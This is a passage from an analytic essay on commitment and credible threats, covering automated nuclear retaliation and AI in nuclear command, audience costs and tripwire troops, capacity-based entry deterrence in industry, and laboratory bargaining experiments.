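An American machine programmed to launch on such a warning could have started a nuclear war in 1979. These alarms are weaker evidence against Perimeter, because it checked for actual explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership. Sunlight on clouds would not have produced either. An accidental detonation or a terrorist bomb in Moscow might have produced both and left nobody in the capital to explain the mistake.

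In *Omnicide*, Daniel Ellsberg argues that the United States and Russia have each unintentionally built a doomsday machine, which includes people, plans and procedures as well as weapons. He thinks a false alarm is one of the most likely triggers. Missiles in fixed silos cause most of the danger because each side must launch them within minutes of a warning or risk losing them. He would therefore scrap all the American ones to remove the pressure to launch quickly, rather than automate the response.

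### Human control in 2025 and 2026

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) describes a growing international consensus on this principle but no agreed definitions and no way to enforce it. The paper calls on the nuclear powers to make a formal commitment, report on their use of AI in nuclear operations and discuss automatic "firebreaks" that would block escalation by AI systems. In July 2026, a group of Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts appealed from Rome for governments to act.

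Governments can keep this promise and still leave people with little real choice. Kimball worries that commanders under pressure will pick from options generated by an algorithm and trust it over their own judgement. Yarynich's officer with a checklist was in a similar position. Leo Keay is more hopeful in RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*. He uses AI simulations to explore how crises might escalate, and argues that refusing such help would leave leaders relying on a handful of historical cases. He also rules out handing launch decisions to machines. The two positions are compatible because planners can spend months questioning a simulation before a crisis, while a president with ten minutes has little time to question an algorithm's options.

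Russian officials no longer hide the Dead Hand completely. On 31 July 2025, Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, alluded to it in an online quarrel with President Donald Trump. The next day, Trump said he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move in response to Medvedev's statements. The allusion won no visible concession, but it was a poor test of an automatic threat because Medvedev does not control Russia's nuclear weapons.

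### Eighty years without nuclear war

The fact that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 is weak evidence about whether automatic systems are safe. A system with a 1% chance each year of starting a war by accident would get through 40 years without one 67% of the time. With a 5% yearly chance, it would do so 13% of the time, so 40 years without an accidental war is much stronger evidence against a 5% risk than against a 1% risk. For Perimeter, the relevant period is the time it has spent switched on, which isn't public and could be zero.

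The absence of war does not show that automatic threats deter. The American public did not learn about Perimeter until after the Cold War, and American leaders may never have wanted to attack. Soviet leaders provide better evidence, because the American threat they faced still depended on human decisions. According to Burr and Savranskaya, a 1968 Soviet Defence Ministry study found that Moscow could not win a nuclear war even by striking first. In a 1972 exercise, after a briefing on what an American attack would do, an officer asked the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to push a button. A general present recalled that Brezhnev trembled and asked his defence minister whether this was definitely an exercise.

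## Public pledges and tripwire troops

A government that won't automate its threats can still make it harder for itself to back down. A leader can threaten an opponent in public, so that voters will be angry if the leader doesn't follow through. Political scientists call the domestic political damage from backing down an audience cost. A government can also station a tripwire force, made up of too few troops to win a battle, where an attacker would have to fight them. An attack on these troops is supposed to draw the country that sent them into the conflict.

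### Tying hands and sinking costs

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways for a leader to show that a threat is serious. Tying hands means creating a penalty, such as an audience cost, that applies only if the leader fails to follow through. Sinking costs means taking on an immediate expense, such as that of mobilising troops, which the leader bears however the other side responds.

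Suppose a government would lose 6 by fighting for an ally. If it gave up the ally without a fight, a keen government would lose 10 and a lukewarm one 4, so only a keen government would fight. Rivals can't tell which kind they face. One rival in five will attack regardless, and the rest will attack any government that has not shown it would resist.

A keen government can prove that it is keen by spending 4 on mobilisation. A lukewarm one won't copy it, because it would lose 4.8 on average by mobilising and only 4 by giving up the ally. Suppose either government can instead make a public pledge with an audience cost of 3. A lukewarm government would then lose 7 by backing down, so it would fight too. A government loses nothing by pledging unless it breaks its word, so both kinds make the pledge.

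| | Mobilising at a cost of 4 | Pledging with an audience cost of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Keen government's average loss | 5.2 | 1.2 |
| Lukewarm government's average loss | 4 (it doesn't mobilise) | 1.2 |
| Chance of war, if both kinds are equally common | 10% | 20% |

The pledge leaves both governments better off on average. It also doubles the risk of war, because a lukewarm government now fights rivals it would otherwise have given way to. Fearon reached the same two conclusions from his model and advised leaders to prefer tying hands when they can. In his model, no government bluffs with either kind of signal.

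Slantchev argues that military moves both sink costs and tie hands. A tripwire force, for example, costs money every year to keep abroad and is also supposed to make it harder to abandon the ally later.

### Do voters punish empty threats?

In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, Tomz (2007) tested for audience costs with experiments in opinion surveys. In the main experiment, 1,127 American adults read about a country that had sent its army to take over a neighbour. Some read that the president stayed out, and others read that the president threatened to push the invaders back and then did nothing. The invasion succeeded in both versions, so any difference in opinion came from the broken threat. Disapproval of the president was 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat. The audience cost also grew with the level of escalation and was especially clear among politically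 active citizens.

A 16-point penalty is substantial, but it binds a president only if going to war would be less unpopular than backing down. If the penalty for fighting were 25 points, backing down would still be the safer choice at home. Trager and Vavreck (2011) objected in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* that Tomz had left this comparison out. They ran two large survey experiments on representative samples that measured approval after every outcome of a crisis, including war.

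A second objection is that the 16 points combine people who dislike a president for breaking his word with people who dislike him for threatening war at all. Tomz's comparison includes both, because the president who stayed out had done neither. In 2016 the political scientists Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger separated them by adding a president who makes the threat and carries it out. Suppose 33% disapprove of staying out, 41% of threatening and then fighting, and 49% of threatening and then backing down. Only the 8 points between fighting and backing down would be punishment for inconsistency. The other 8 would be punishment for belligerence, which the president incurs by making the threat and can't undo by carrying it out. In Fearon's terms, that part is a sunk cost and doesn't tie the president's hands. Kertzer and Brutger concluded that the earlier experiments may overestimate how much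 people care about inconsistency, and that the balance between the two punishments varies considerably with who supports the leader.

Leaders can also reduce the penalty for backing down by explaining themselves. In *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021), the political scientists Dan Reiter and Paul Poast cite surveys in which a president's rhetoric significantly lowered that penalty.

### The missing cases

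Audience costs appear much less important in historical research. In 2011 Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard searched the crises since 1945 for leaders whose public threats had made it hard to back down, and found hardly any. Leaders regarded clear, binding threats as imprudent. Voters cared more about the policy than about whether it matched the leader's words, and Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a dovish public punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. Voters who worried about national honour did so whether or not the leader had made a threat. A year later, the historian Marc Trachtenberg examined a dozen great-power crises and found little evidence that audience costs were crucial in any of them.

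Defenders of the theory reply that audience costs are hard to observe. Kenneth Schultz had argued in 2001 that leaders who expect heavy punishment for backing down avoid making threats they might have to abandon. If 100 leaders are considering a bluff, and voters would punish 90 of them harshly and forgive the other 10, only those 10 will bluff. A historian who studies empty threats will find 10 forgiven leaders and may conclude that voters don't mind. An experiment avoids this problem because the researcher decides which imaginary president backs down.

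This is a good explanation for the shortage of punished leaders, but a weaker one for the shortage of leaders who bound themselves and got their way. Fearon's advice would lead us to expect such successes. When a pledge works, the opponent gives in because it thinks the leader can no longer retreat, and its internal records should show some of that reasoning. Snyder and Borghard found that authoritarian governments did not see threats from democracies the way the theory assumes.

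Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, offers a simpler reason for the missing pledges: leaders fear being dragged into the wrong war. He accepts that some ways of tying hands would work, and thinks leaders avoid them because they would. According to Reiter, every alliance treaty since 1945 contains language that lets a signatory stay out of a war without violating the treaty. President Lyndon Johnson believed in 1964 that an alliance obliged him to defend South Vietnam, but Reiter treats this as an exception.

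This fits Fearon's logic if war is costly enough. In the example above, suppose war costs 30 instead of 6, and a lukewarm government can make a pledge strong enough to force itself to fight. One rival in five would still attack, so the pledge would bring an average loss of 6, more than the 4 the government would lose by giving up the ally. It would therefore choose not to make the pledge. Costs on that scale are easy to imagine when a war could turn nuclear.

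### How a token force is supposed to work

Schelling's example of a tripwire was the Western garrison in Berlin, which could not have held the city but whose soldiers' deaths would have forced their governments to act. Slantchev adds a second function of such troops, which he compares to plate glass. An opponent can often get around a threat by taking steps too small to justify a war, first sending military advisers, then a few tanks, then closing a road. If foreign troops stand in the way, the opponent has to attack with enough force to overcome them, and nobody can mistake that for a border incident.

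Reiter and Poast doubt that the deaths of a few soldiers would force a government to act. American troops died in Beirut in 1983 and in Mogadishu in 1993, and both times the United States eventually withdrew without a public backlash. After German attacks on two American destroyers killed 126 people in the autumn of 1941, President Franklin Roosevelt ordered no retaliation, and naval recruitment fell by 15%. These cases are imperfect tests because none of the men were guarding an ally's border against invasion, but they show that a public can suffer such losses without demanding a wider war.

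Their other objection holds even if the garrison's deaths would make people angry. An attacker may hope to win so quickly that intervention is hopeless before it starts, which strategists call a *fait accompli*. Once the attacker has dug in, the defending government must either accept the loss or fight a much harder war than it would have faced on the first day.

### Korea, Belgium and Berlin

Reiter and Poast's best evidence comes from Korea. In March 1949 the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, asked Stalin to support an invasion of the South. When Stalin asked how many American troops were there, Kim said there might be 20,000, alongside a South Korean army of about 60,000. Stalin refused, partly because the Americans would interfere. By September the North Koreans estimated that between 500 and 2,400 American troops were left, and American officials described this remaining force as a tripwire.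 Stalin approved the invasion in April 1950, insisting that it be over before the Americans could "come to their senses".

The tripwire failed to deter the attack, but the comparison with 1949 is weaker evidence than it looks. When a country brings home most of 20,000 soldiers, it weakens the defence and also suggests that it cares less about the place. Reiter and Poast answer that Soviet and Chinese officials dismissed a speech by the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, that seemed to leave South Korea outside the American defence perimeter, and that Stalin went on worrying about American intervention. His demand for speed suggests that he was considering what the Americans could do in time as well as what they wanted to do. But other things had changed between the two decisions, including the first Soviet nuclear test and the Communist victory in China. Reiter and Poast say only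 that the withdrawal contributed to the attack.

They also argue that a large British force in Belgium before 1914 would have deterred Germany, whose plan depended on crossing the country quickly. German planners did worry about meeting British troops there. But Britain had sent none, so the argument is counterfactual and offers little evidence of how a small force would have fared.

Believers in tripwires usually cite Berlin, because the Soviet army never attacked the garrison there. Reiter and Poast report that archives opened since then contain no Soviet plan to invade West Berlin, not even a contingency plan. They conclude that the garrison had nothing to deter. That may go too far, since an effective threat could have kept the Soviets from considering an invasion at all. But given the archives, the long peace in Berlin can no longer count as proof that the tripwire worked.

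Broader data are more favorable to stationing troops abroad. Using records since the Second World War, Gartzke and Kagotani (2017), in *Being There*, found that deterrence was more successful when a larger share of American military capability was on an ally's own territory. It failed more often when a larger share was nearby but outside that territory. They interpret forces on an ally's soil as a sign of commitment and offshore forces as a source of doubt about American intentions. Their measure includes large garrisons that could defend the ally as well as forces too small to do so, so it is stronger evidence for stationing troops abroad than for tripwires. *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), a University of Chicago dissertation, defends small forces specifically, on the theory that nationalism will compel a country to respond when someone attacks its soldiers.

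### Would the public want revenge?

In *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea are a viable tripwire?* (2018), Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward tested the public reaction directly. In their experiment, 1,200 online participants each judged five pairs of imaginary invasions, which differed at random in 15 respects. The table shows how each feature changed support for American intervention.

| Feature of the scenario | Compared with | Change in support (percentage points) |
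|---|---|---|
| A few thousand US troops in the invaded country | No troops | +3 |
| Tens of thousands of US troops there | No troops | +3 |
| Alliance treaty | No treaty | +5 |
| Even odds of success | Almost certain success | −6 |
| Probable failure | Almost certain success | −15 |
| Several thousand US casualties expected | Several hundred | −8 |
| More than 10,000 US casualties expected | Several hundred | −17 |

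A few thousand soldiers changed opinion as much as tens of thousands did, as tripwire theory would predict, but both effects were small. Opinion changed five times as much when an intervention would probably fail. This strengthens the argument about the *fait accompli*, because an attacker who wins quickly makes a successful intervention look unlikely.

The scenarios did not include an attack on the American troops themselves, the event that is supposed to trip the wire. Musgrave and Ward added such attacks in two further experiments, reported in *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021). The attacks raised support for escalation only modestly, and the pattern fitted a wish for revenge better than a concern for the country's reputation. In a different setting, Tomz had similarly found that disapproval of a president who failed to carry out a threat rose if 20 Americans had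 died in the early fighting.

If revenge is the main motive, the leader has more control over it than Schelling's theory implies. Reiter and Poast cite research by Rachel Stein, who found that leaders draw on the public's desire for revenge when they want support for war, but that this desire does not push reluctant leaders into one. On this view, soldiers' deaths make it easier for a president to intervene but do not force the decision.

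Because the researchers assign the details of a story at random, all of these experiments can establish that one detail changes what people say about it. They can't reproduce weeks of news coverage, funerals and attacks from the opposition, any of which might magnify a modest effect. They also don't measure what a president believes voters will do, and a president close to an election may fear a loss of three points that a safer one would ignore. Deterrence also depends on the attacker's guess about how that president will react. An attacker who overestimates the American appetite for revenge will be deterred, and one who underestimates it may attack, whether or not the surveys are right. Stalin's questions to Kim are better evidence about that guess than any poll of American voters, though they come from a single crisis.

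### NATO's eastern flank

Allies want to know whether anyone would come to help them and whether the help would be any use. In *Rethinking Reassurance* (2018), Brian Blankenship and Erik Lin-Greenberg report interviews with former senior officials from the Baltic states, who said that both American soldiers at risk and advanced weapons gave them confidence. Many wanted help against Russian air power in particular. Blankenship and Lin-Greenberg recommend drones and ship-based air defences, partly because a president would have less reason to withdraw them in a crisis. This reverses the logic of the tripwire, in which the danger to soldiers makes the promise believable because their deaths would give a reason for revenge that the loss of a drone would not.

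When Reiter and Poast wrote, NATO had a multinational battalion in each Baltic state, and some observers regarded these as tripwires. A 2016 RAND Corporation war game had found that Russian forces could reach the outskirts of Riga and Tallinn in about 60 hours. *Visibility Vulnerability First Mover Incentives* (2026), from the Dutch institute Clingendael, accepts that the forward presence reassures allies but argues that reassurance has no military effect in itself. It recommends dispersed forces that are hard to detect, with a limited human presence, because an enemy with constant surveillance can find targets quickly. The same soldiers can't easily serve as a visible tripwire and stay hidden enough to survive the first hours of a war.

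Another weakness of tripwire troops is that the government that sent them can withdraw them. In May 2026, according to Foreign Affairs' *The Coming Crisis of NATO Deterrence* (2026), the United States announced that it was withdrawing about 5,000 troops from Germany and abruptly cancelled the deployment of a combat team of 4,000 to 5,000 to Poland, though the White House suggested that other forces might still go there. RUSI's *NATO 3.0* says American officials believe the nuclear guarantee can make up for such reductions, but argues that the troops help make that guarantee credible by acting as a tripwire that links American security to Europe's.

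If so, the link lasts only as long as the deployment. A government that can cancel a rotation in peacetime can also bring its soldiers home when a crisis begins, before anyone has fired on them. Blankenship and Lin-Greenberg had already raised this concern in 2018. An attacker who expects a withdrawal has a reason to threaten first and wait for the troops to leave.

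## Firms that build capacity to keep rivals out

A government can bring its tripwire troops home, but a company can't recover most of what it spends on a specialised factory. Economists call this unrecoverable spending a sunk cost. Since the 1970s they have studied whether an established firm, the incumbent, can use sunk costs to keep a new firm, the entrant, out of its market. Unlike military history, industry offers many similar cases in which researchers can measure what each side built and when.

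### Why a threat to flood the market is empty

Suppose the price of a product is 120 minus the total number of units produced. Each unit of capacity costs 30, producing a unit with it costs another 30, and a newcomer must also pay 150 to enter. The incumbent has not built any capacity yet, but it warns that it will produce 60 units if anyone enters. The price would then be at most 60, which is the entrant's cost per unit, so the entrant could not make a profit.

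The entrant can ignore this warning. If both firms produce 20 units, the price is 80, each earns 400 before the entry cost, and neither could earn more by producing a different amount. If the incumbent carried out its threat while the entrant produced 20, the price would fall to 40 and the incumbent would lose 1,200. The entrant expects the incumbent to produce 20 units, so it enters and earns 250 after the entry cost.

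The incumbent can change this by building capacity before the entrant decides, as Avinash Dixit showed in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (Dixit, 1979; published in a journal in 1980). If the incumbent builds about 35.5 units of capacity, an entrant's best reply is to produce about 12.2 units, which would sell for about 72 each. The entrant would earn 150, just enough to cover the entry cost, so it would gain nothing by entering.

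The incumbent would use all this capacity against an entrant. Its last unit of output would add about 37 to revenue and cost only 30 to produce, because the plant already exists. If the firm still had to pay for the capacity, that unit would cost 60 and would not be worth producing. Building early therefore makes the high output worthwhile, and the entrant can work this out.

With the entrant kept out, the incumbent sells 35.5 units at 84.5 each and earns about 870. If it had invested as a leader but let the entrant in, it would have built 30 units, the entrant would have produced 15, and the incumbent would have earned 450.

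### The limit on credible capacity

In this example, the threat is credible only up to 40 units. Suppose the incumbent builds capacity for 50. If a rival enters and produces 10, the incumbent does best by producing 40 and leaving the rest of its capacity idle. The price is then 70 and the entrant earns 100 before its entry cost. It would earn the same if the incumbent had built capacity for 500, so no amount of capacity can keep out a rival whose entry cost is below 100.

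| Entry cost | Incumbent builds | Does the rival enter? | Incumbent earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 30 | No | 900 |
| 150 | 35.5 | No | 870 |
| 110 | 39 | No | 819 |
| 50 | 30 | Yes | 450 |

When the entry cost is 300, the incumbent keeps the rival out by building the same capacity it would build if it had no rival. At 50, it can't keep the rival out and doesn't try. It builds extra capacity to deter entry only when the entry cost is between these levels.

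Spence's earlier theory, in *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing* (1977), had no such limit. He argued that an incumbent deters entry by having enough capacity to make a newcomer unprofitable, even if some of it sits idle while the incumbent has the market to itself, whereas capacity is never idle in Dixit's model. Suppose the entry cost is only 25. If the entrant believes that the incumbent would run its whole plant, 50 units are enough to keep it out. The incumbent then produces 45, holds 5 in reserve and earns 525, more than the 450 it would get by sharing the market. But the incumbent would run only 40 of its 50 units after entry, so the entrant would earn 100, four times its entry cost. *Entry Deterrence and Predation*, a set of lecture notes from the Athens University of Economics and Business, traces Spence's result to this reliance on a threat the incumbent would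 not carry out, which means his equilibrium is not subgame perfect.

Later theorists found conditions in which idle capacity can deter rivals after all. According to AUEB, Jeremy Bulow, John Geanakoplos and Paul Klemperer showed in 1985 that idle capacity can reappear when the shape of demand leads a firm to expand when its rival does. *Capacity Precommitment as a Barrier to Entry* (Deneckere and Faith, 2000) found that an incumbent may hold idle capacity if the firms compete on price and need time to build. *Demand Growth and Strategically Useful Idle Capacity* (Robles, 2000) shows that idle capacity can be useful in a growing market.

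Uncertainty makes deterrence more expensive. Maskin (1999), in *Uncertainty and entry deterrence*, explains that when demand is low, an incumbent would rather leave part of its plant idle than sell everything cheaply, which keeps the price up and helps an entrant. Suppose the 120 in the example is equally likely to be 140 or 100, and the firms find out which only after they have built. An entrant facing 35.5 units of capacity would now expect to earn about 204 and would enter. The incumbent must build about 43 units to keep it out, and its expected profit falls from 870 to about 770. Maskin proves that a little uncertainty does not reduce what an incumbent earns by letting the rival in, so some incumbents will find deterrence no longer worthwhile.

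### Binding the customers instead

An incumbent can also bind its customers with contracts. AUEB describes a model of this that Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton published in 1987. In round numbers, a buyer will pay up to £100 for a product that costs the incumbent £50 to make. A rival may enter the market, with a cost anywhere from zero to £100. If the buyer waits instead of signing a contract, there is a 50% chance that the rival's cost is lower than the incumbent's and the price is £50. Otherwise the buyer pays £100. The buyer therefore saves £25 on average.

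The incumbent offers a contract at £75 with a £50 penalty for buying elsewhere. The buyer is no worse off on average, so it signs. A rival must now charge £25 or less to win the sale, and the chance of entry falls to 25%. The incumbent's expected profit rises from £25 to about £31, mostly at the rival's expense.

This contract resembles Schelling's house bet and has the same weakness. If a rival with a cost of £40 appears, the three parties could gain £10 by cancelling the contract and sharing the saving. The contract therefore excludes such a rival only if they can't easily renegotiate.

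### When being tough backfires

Building capacity pays in Dixit's model partly because the rival responds by producing less, but rivals don't always back off. *Multimarket Oligopoly* (Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, 1983; journal version 1985) distinguishes two cases. Firms' choices are strategic substitutes if a more aggressive move by one makes aggression less profitable for the other, which then backs off. They are strategic complements if it makes aggression more profitable, so the other responds in kind. Choices in Chicken are strategic substitutes, since a driver who is sure the other will go straight does best to swerve.

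When firms compete on price, a firm often responds to a rival's price cut by cutting its own price. Suppose two firms make similar products at no cost, and each sells 60 units minus three times its own price plus twice its rival's price. If neither commits to a price in advance, both charge 15 and earn 675. If one firm commits to a price of 12, the other cuts its price to 14, and the first firm earns only 624. If it commits to 18 instead, the other raises its price to 16, and the first firm earns 684, so it gains by committing to compete less aggressively. Fudenberg and Tirole (1984) named such strategies in *The Fat-Cat Effect, the Puppy-Dog Ploy, and the Lean and Hungry Look*. A firm using the puppy-dog ploy stays small and unthreatening so that its rivals have no reason to fight.

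The advice changes if toughness can keep the rival out altogether. In the pricing example, the rival earns 588 when the first firm commits to a price of 12. If entering the market costs 600, the rival stays away, although it would have entered against a price of 15. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, a firm that wants to deter entry should overinvest in anything that makes it a tougher competitor, such as cutting its costs, and underinvest in anything that makes it softer. For example, it should limit advertising that enlarges the whole market, because a larger market attracts entrants.

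Before making a commitment, a firm needs to know whether it can still keep its rival out and, if not, how the rival will respond. A commitment to a low price can preserve a monopoly if it keeps the rival out, but it can start a price war if it doesn't.

### Chemical plants

Researchers have trouble recognising deterrence because a firm in a growing market would add capacity anyway. If Dixit is right, they can't rely on unused plants as evidence either. The incumbent in the example builds 35.5 units of capacity instead of 30 and uses all of it.

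The best-known case is DuPont's expansion in titanium dioxide, a white pigment used in paint and paper. In the early 1970s, higher ore prices and pollution rules raised its competitors' costs, while DuPont had a process that could use cheaper ore. It planned to build enough capacity to supply most of the growth in American demand, and its market share rose from about 30% in 1972 to 42% in 1977. The US Federal Trade Commission accused it of trying to monopolise the market, but dismissed the case in 1980 after concluding that the expansion was a reasonable response to DuPont's lower costs and expected demand. In 1945, an American appeals court had judged the aluminium producer Alcoa much more harshly for building capacity ahead of demand.

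DuPont's rivals held back, as Dixit's model predicts. But DuPont had the lowest costs, and the firm with the lowest costs would normally expand the most even without trying to deter rivals, so we can't tell from this case whether DuPont expanded to deter them or because its costs were lower.

Lieberman (1987), in *Excess Capacity as a Barrier to Entry*, studied 38 chemical products using individual cases and statistical models of when firms invest. Comparing incumbents with newcomers can isolate deterrence, because both respond to growing demand but incumbents have more reason to guard the market. Lieberman found that the two groups generally invested in similar ways, and that incumbents rarely built excess capacity to keep others out.

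This is strong evidence against Spence's theory but weaker evidence against Dixit's, in which firms use the extra capacity. The similarity between incumbents and newcomers counts more against Dixit's theory, although newcomers may also want to deter later entrants.

Lieberman's (1987) companion study of 39 chemical products, *Postentry Investment and Market Structure in the Chemical Processing Industries*, found that incumbents in highly concentrated industries invested faster after a newcomer arrived, but cut back to make room when another incumbent expanded. Ordinary growth doesn't easily explain this difference. But capacity built after entry comes too late to deter that entrant and can only punish it or warn others. A firm following Dixit's strategy would have built earlier.

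### Airlines

Goolsbee and Syverson (2008), in *How Do Incumbents Respond to the Threat of Entry?*, studied how airlines responded to the threat of competition from Southwest Airlines, a low-cost American carrier. Southwest added 21 airports between 1993 and 2002, according to Chicago Booth's *The Threat of Southwest Airlines*. Once Southwest flies from the airports at both ends of a route, it becomes much more likely to start flying between them. Goolsbee and Syverson could therefore identify when the threat arose and see what other airlines did before Southwest entered.

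The other airlines cut their fares significantly. More than half of Southwest's total effect on fares came before it had carried any passengers on the route. The airlines cut fares only on the threatened routes, not on routes from competing airports nearby that Southwest didn't serve, so a general fall in the region's fares can't explain the cuts. Growing demand can't easily explain them either, since it would tend to raise fares.

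A fare cut is a poor commitment because an airline can reverse it the same day. It might still deter Southwest from entering a route by signalling that the incumbent has low costs, but the incumbent hasn't given up any options. Or the incumbent may expect Southwest to enter anyway and want to win loyal customers first. In a 2004 draft, Goolsbee and Syverson found suggestive evidence for this second motive in frequent-flyer programmes, and only weak evidence that incumbents added capacity. In the published version, they call the evidence on deterrence mixed.

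A newer study, *Network Effects and Incumbent Response to Entry Threats* (2025), reaches a different result on capacity. It uses data from 1999 to 2022 and compares each route with itself over time, while allowing for changes that affect all routes.

| | Before Southwest enters the route | After it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbents' fares | Down 6–8% | Down 16–18% |
| Incumbents' capacity | Up 10–40% | Up 27–46% |

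Some of the extra capacity appeared up to six quarters before Southwest was present at both airports. Incumbents may have expected Southwest to enter and added capacity early to deter it. But incumbents and Southwest could also have been responding to growth on the same route, which the comparison can't fully account for. Aircraft are also a weaker commitment than a chemical plant because an airline can move them to another route. The evidence that incumbents were responding to the threat seems to me stronger for the fare cuts than for the added flights, although added flights are closer to the capacity investment in Dixit's theory.

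### Medicines and casinos

In 2011 the economists Glenn Ellison and Sara Fisher Ellison used the pattern in the entry-cost table above as a test for deterrence. An incumbent has no reason to deter rivals in a very small market, where none will come, or in a very large one, where they will come whatever it does. A firm that invests only for ordinary reasons should spend steadily more, or steadily less, as its market grows, but one that also wants to deter rivals should depart from that trend in medium-sized markets.

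They applied this to about 60 drugs whose patents expired in the late 1980s and early 1990s, opening their markets to cheap generic copies. Incumbents in medium-sized markets advertised less than this steady pattern would predict, and were more likely to cut advertising just before the patent ran out. Cutting advertising could deter entry because advertising to doctors increases demand for a drug, and pharmacists can fill many of those prescriptions with a generic. Less advertising therefore leaves a smaller market, which is less attractive to enter.

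The test is clever because growth alone shouldn't produce a dip in the middle. A search for excess capacity could miss deterrence completely here, since these firms tried to discourage rivals by spending less. But cutting advertising is a weak commitment because a drug company can start advertising again. It works mainly by reducing demand by the time generic firms decide whether to enter.

J. Anthony Cookson's 2018 study of American casinos comes closer to Dixit's original idea. He collected records of planned casinos, including many that never opened, so he could observe threats of entry that failed as well as those that succeeded. Existing casinos expanded when someone planned a rival nearby, and the expansions made the planned casinos less likely to open.

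If a booming local economy had caused the expansions, it should have helped the planned casinos too. Cookson found that they did worse where incumbents expanded, which is some of the best field evidence that sunk capacity deters entry. But an incumbent may expand because it hears that a rival's financing or licence is in trouble and expects to keep the customers. In that case, the expansion would not have caused the rival's plan to fail.

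### An experiment in which going first was enough

A laboratory experiment can remove the problem of growth by fixing demand. Brandts, Cabrales and Charness (2007), in *Forward induction and entry deterrence*, recruited 108 participants in Barcelona, who each played 25 rounds with changing partners. In each round, two players chose whether to enter a market that had room for one. A player who entered alone received 120 points, a player who stayed out received 60, and both received nothing if both entered.

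Thirty-six people played the version based on Dixit's model, in which the incumbent could first pay half the cost of going in. An incumbent who did this and then stayed out received only 30, so the other player had good reason to expect that an incumbent who had paid early would go in.

| | Incumbent alone in the market | Entrant alone in the market |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent paid early | 88% | 2% |
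| Incumbent did not pay early | 56% | 12% |

Given how entrants played, an incumbent who always paid early and entered the market would have averaged 102.5 points, compared with 80 for one who entered without paying early. Yet incumbents paid early only 42% of the time. Even when they didn't, they ended up alone in the market nearly five times as often as entrants did.

The other 72 participants played a version based on the model in Kyle Bagwell and Ramey's *Capacity, Entry, and Forward Induction* (1996). Here the entrant could also pay early, and chose after the incumbent. In theory, this gives the entrant the market. By forward induction, an entrant who pays early must intend to go in, so the incumbent should give way. The model could have explained why real incumbents seldom build excess capacity. But in the experiment, the incumbent ended up alone in the market 45% of the time and the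 entrant only 15%. Both went in 27% of the time. The entrant's best plan turned out to be never to pay early and always to stay out.

Players responded to early payments. When only the entrant had paid, it entered 87% of the time and the incumbent entered 51% of the time, compared with 36% and 72% when neither had paid. The experiment may understate this effect, because participants had to submit complete plans in advance instead of reacting to a payment they had just seen.

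Brandts and colleagues think that many players assumed that whoever moves first should get the market. The instructions never used the words "incumbent" and "entrant", and the two players submitted their plans without seeing each other's choices, so the assumption came from little more than the order in which the instructions described the moves. If real firms share it, an incumbent could keep its market without building extra capacity, which would fit Lieberman's results. Students playing for a few points may defer more easily than a company that could enter a profitable market, but a real entrant has far more reason to believe that its rival will stay.

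## Laboratory bargaining with the power to commit

In the entry experiment by Brandts and colleagues, a player who made a commitment could win either the whole market or nothing. When people divide a sum of money, researchers can also see how much a committed player asks for. In most of the experiments below, players who could bind themselves asked for about half, even when in theory they could take nearly everything.

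### Committing before an offer

Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, had 288 students in Jena, Germany, divide 12 euros in pairs. One student, the proposer, suggested a division, which the other, the responder, could accept or reject. A breakdown left the proposer with 2 euros and the responder with nothing, so an agreement was worth an extra 10 euros to the pair. Students kept the same role for 16 rounds and met a new partner in each. A third of them played each of three versions:

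- In the ultimatum game, the responder privately set the smallest share they would accept, and the proposer made an offer without seeing it.
- In the second version, the responder announced a binding minimum before the proposer made an offer.
- In the third, both players announced binding minimums at the same moment, and the proposer then made an offer.

If everyone cares only about money, the proposer should take all 12 euros in the ultimatum game, because the responder gains nothing by refusing. When only the responder can commit, the responder should demand 10, which leaves the proposer 2 euros, the same as if bargaining breaks down. When both can commit, any two demands that add up to 12 and leave the proposer at least 2 can form an equilibrium. But the proposer does better to wait, see the responder's demand and claim the rest, since a commitment might be incompatible with that demand.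 The responder should therefore demand 10 here too.

No responder demanded 10. Chlaß and Miettinen put the average commitment at 6.4 euros, which is slightly too high because their method treats a demand for 6 as lying between 6 and 7. The most common demand was exactly half. When both could commit, almost everyone in both roles ended up demanding 5 or 6, although the proposers did not need to commit.

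| Estimated earnings in the last round (euros) | Proposer | Responder |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum game | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| Only the responder can commit | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Both can commit | About 6 | About 6 |

The power to commit raised the responder's earnings by more than 2 euros and barely reduced the proposer's. The gain came from agreements that would otherwise not have been reached. By the last round, agreement was more likely than in the ultimatum game, by 21 percentage points when only the responder could commit and by 26 points when both could.

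This surprised Chlaß and Miettinen because theory predicts no breakdowns in any version. They also expected that a responder who alone could commit would behave like a proposer in the ultimatum game, since each can in effect make a final demand. But in the ultimatum game, proposers' demands grew over the 16 rounds and responders kept rejecting them, while breakdowns almost disappeared in the commitment games.

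### Reciprocity and equal opportunity

A dislike of unequal shares doesn't explain why the same power leads to different demands in the two games. Chlaß and Miettinen prefer two other explanations. One is reciprocity, in which a player turns spiteful when the other's move makes an equal share impossible.

Suppose a spiteful player values an outcome at their own earnings minus two thirds of the other player's. If the responder commits to 7 euros, the proposer can get only 5, which is worth 5 − 4.67, or 0.33, to them. The proposer prefers a breakdown, which is worth 2. A commitment to 6 leaves the proposer half the money and causes no spite, so the proposer accepts it. In the ultimatum game, a responder values an offer of 4 euros at 4 − 5.33 and a breakdown at 0 − 1.33. These are equal, so 4 is the lowest offer the responder will accept. With the same degree of spite, a proposer can therefore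 keep 8 euros in the ultimatum game, while a responder who can commit gets at most 6.

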